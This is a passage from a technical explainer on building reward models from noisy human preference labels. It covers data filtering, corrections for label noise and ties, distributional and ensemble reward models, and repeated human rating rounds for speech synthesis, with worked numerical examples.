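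### Dropping difficult pairs

Many teams try to improve a reward model by removing the labels they trust least. The SpeechJudge team collected 99,000 pairs, then took the majority vote on each pair and removed ties, which left 79,000. Removing pairs in which one clip had a much higher word error rate left 44,000. The team set aside 2,000 of these for testing and trained on the other 42,000.

The larger of these cuts removed pairs that were probably easy to judge. If one clip is garbled, raters choose the other whatever its intonation, so the label is weak evidence about naturalness. That is a good reason to drop a pair, but it is unrelated to disagreement among raters.

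*UniSRM* filtered its data differently. Gemini first labelled each pair of clips, and three people then judged the pairs used for reinforcement learning and testing. A pair stayed in the data only if at least two people agreed on a winner and Gemini's label matched.

This filter removes less disagreement than it seems to. Three people who must each pick one of two clips always produce a majority, so a pair can fail the majority requirement only if someone marks it as invalid. If all three are guessing, their majority still has a 50% chance of matching Gemini's label, which keeps the pair in. The filter also removes every pair on which people overruled Gemini, even unanimously, so a model trained on these data can't learn where Gemini is wrong. The researchers did not measure the filter's effect on its own.

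Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and used such cases for the reinforcement learning stage of SpeechJudge. After the first stage, which trained the model on the 25,000 pairs that Gemini had judged correctly, its accuracy was 75.3%. Reinforcement learning on the other 17,000 raised this to 77.2%, and accuracy on the voice actors' recordings rose from 40.8% to 62.4%. The two stages used different training methods, so the difficult pairs may not account for all of the improvement. But pairs that are difficult for a model can be among the most useful for training if people judge them reliably.

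Pairs that people find difficult are noisier, but they also contain information. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 judgements of "much better" and dropped 382 slight preferences and 148 ties, because people often changed their minds about "slightly better". Its model then predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices correctly, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge, but both figures apply only to clear preferences.

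People repeated 58.6% of their slight preferences and 73.9% of their strong ones, which suggests they had picked the answer they really preferred about 71% of the time when the preference was slight and 85% when it was strong. The information in a label grows roughly with the square of the distance between its accuracy and 50%, so a slight preference carries a little over a third as much information as a strong one. The 382 slight preferences would then carry as much information as about 140 strong ones, nearly half the number of strong preferences the team kept. This estimate is rough because the test of repeated judgements was small.

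Filtering out hard comparisons does the most harm when the systems are good, because they may differ mainly in those cases. Suppose a team compares two good voices on 100 sentences. Voice A makes an obvious mistake on 10 sentences, and voice B makes one on 10 others. On the remaining 80, raters choose A 60% of the time because its phrasing is slightly better. A wins 58% of the comparisons overall. If the team keeps only the 20 clear cases, A wins 50%, and a reward model trained on them learns to penalize obvious mistakes but nothing about phrasing.

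### Using weaker labels without dropping them

A team can adjust the loss to allow for unreliable labels. If a known share ε of labels flips at random, the probability of seeing a label for *x* is

ε + (1 − 2ε) · P

Training with this probability in place of P undoes the shrinkage. With ε = 0.2 and 74% of labels for *x*, the fitted P is 90% and the gap is 2.2 again. A single wrong label also pushes the gap down less. At a gap of 2.2, the force is 0.21 instead of 0.9.

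The same correction makes shared errors worse. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model that assumes 20% of choices are randomly flipped will estimate the true preference at 67%. The bonus for length rises from 0.41 to 0.69.

Ties are also worth keeping. Suppose 20 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 70 call a tie. Without the ties, A wins two thirds of the votes and the reward model learns a gap of 0.69. If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, A has 55% and the gap is 0.20. Dropping ties teaches the reward model to give too much weight to a difference most raters didn't notice, and training will then optimize for it.

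Counting strength of preference can change which output wins. When two voices read instructions for a medicine, 11 raters found A slightly better and 9 found it much worse because it slurred the dose. The ordinary loss gives A a lead of 0.20. If each strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, B leads by 0.90. Choosing the weight means judging how bad a slurred dose is, and the weighting gives more influence to raters who say "much" too readily.

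### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the model predicts

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(*s*(*x*)² + *s*(*y*)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve from Thurstone's model. A wide distribution means that people, or the instructions they followed, disagree about the answer. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of a fixed set of scores.

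The researchers tested this on a collection of chatbot comparisons in which half the labels say which answer is more helpful and the other half say which is less harmful. The reward models never saw which question the rater had answered. The test used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one:

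| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
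| The same, scored by its 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that predicted a distribution preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution reduced the rate of preferring the harmful answer from 25.1% to 13.4%, and lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. A harmful answer that is also helpful has a wide distribution, so its 1st percentile is low. Siththaranjan and colleagues only compared scores for existing answers, so the results don't show whether the improvement would remain if a chatbot were trained on those scores.

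Cautious scoring works better for avoiding harmful answers than for judging matters of taste. If 70% of listeners love a lively voice and 30% hate it, the 1st percentile of its ratings will be low, so a bland voice that nobody minds will score higher.

These distributions show disagreement in the ratings. To penalize a reward model's own uncertainty as well, a team can train several reward models and subtract a measure of their disagreement from their average score. Suppose five models all score one answer 4, and score another 8, 7, 1, 2 and 7. The second answer has a higher average, 5 against 4, but its scores have a standard deviation of 2.9. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the second answer to 2.1, while the first stays at 4 and ranks higher.

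Aouad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ensembles and similar penalties reduced over-optimisation. But agreement between models can be misleading, like the narrow prediction intervals on unfamiliar audio. If all five models learned from raters who favour long answers, all five will overrate a padded answer, and there will be no disagreement to subtract from its score.

### Collecting new ratings during training

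As a system changes, it produces outputs unlike those people originally rated. New ratings can correct errors that were absent from the earlier outputs. For example, people can hear that a voice has become monotone even if no earlier clip had that fault.

Shin and colleagues tried this after their automatic reward had failed. They returned to the original voice, generated new clips, and had people choose between 200 pairs. They trained the voice on these choices with DPO, then repeated the process twice with new clips and new ratings:

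| Version | Wrong characters | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original voice | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| After round 1 | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| After round 2 | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| After round 3 | 3.30% | 1,064 |

Every round rated much higher than the automatic reward, which ended at 754, but only round 2 rated higher than the original voice. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and with about 130 comparisons per system, it could be due to chance. The error rate was higher than the original's in every round. So the evidence that human ratings avoided the monotone voice is much stronger than the evidence that they improved on the original.

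Shin and colleagues suspect that round 3 did worse because the clips in each new pair had become more alike, which made them harder for the raters to compare. If so, later rounds would need more ratings per pair, or pairs chosen so that people can hear the difference between the clips.
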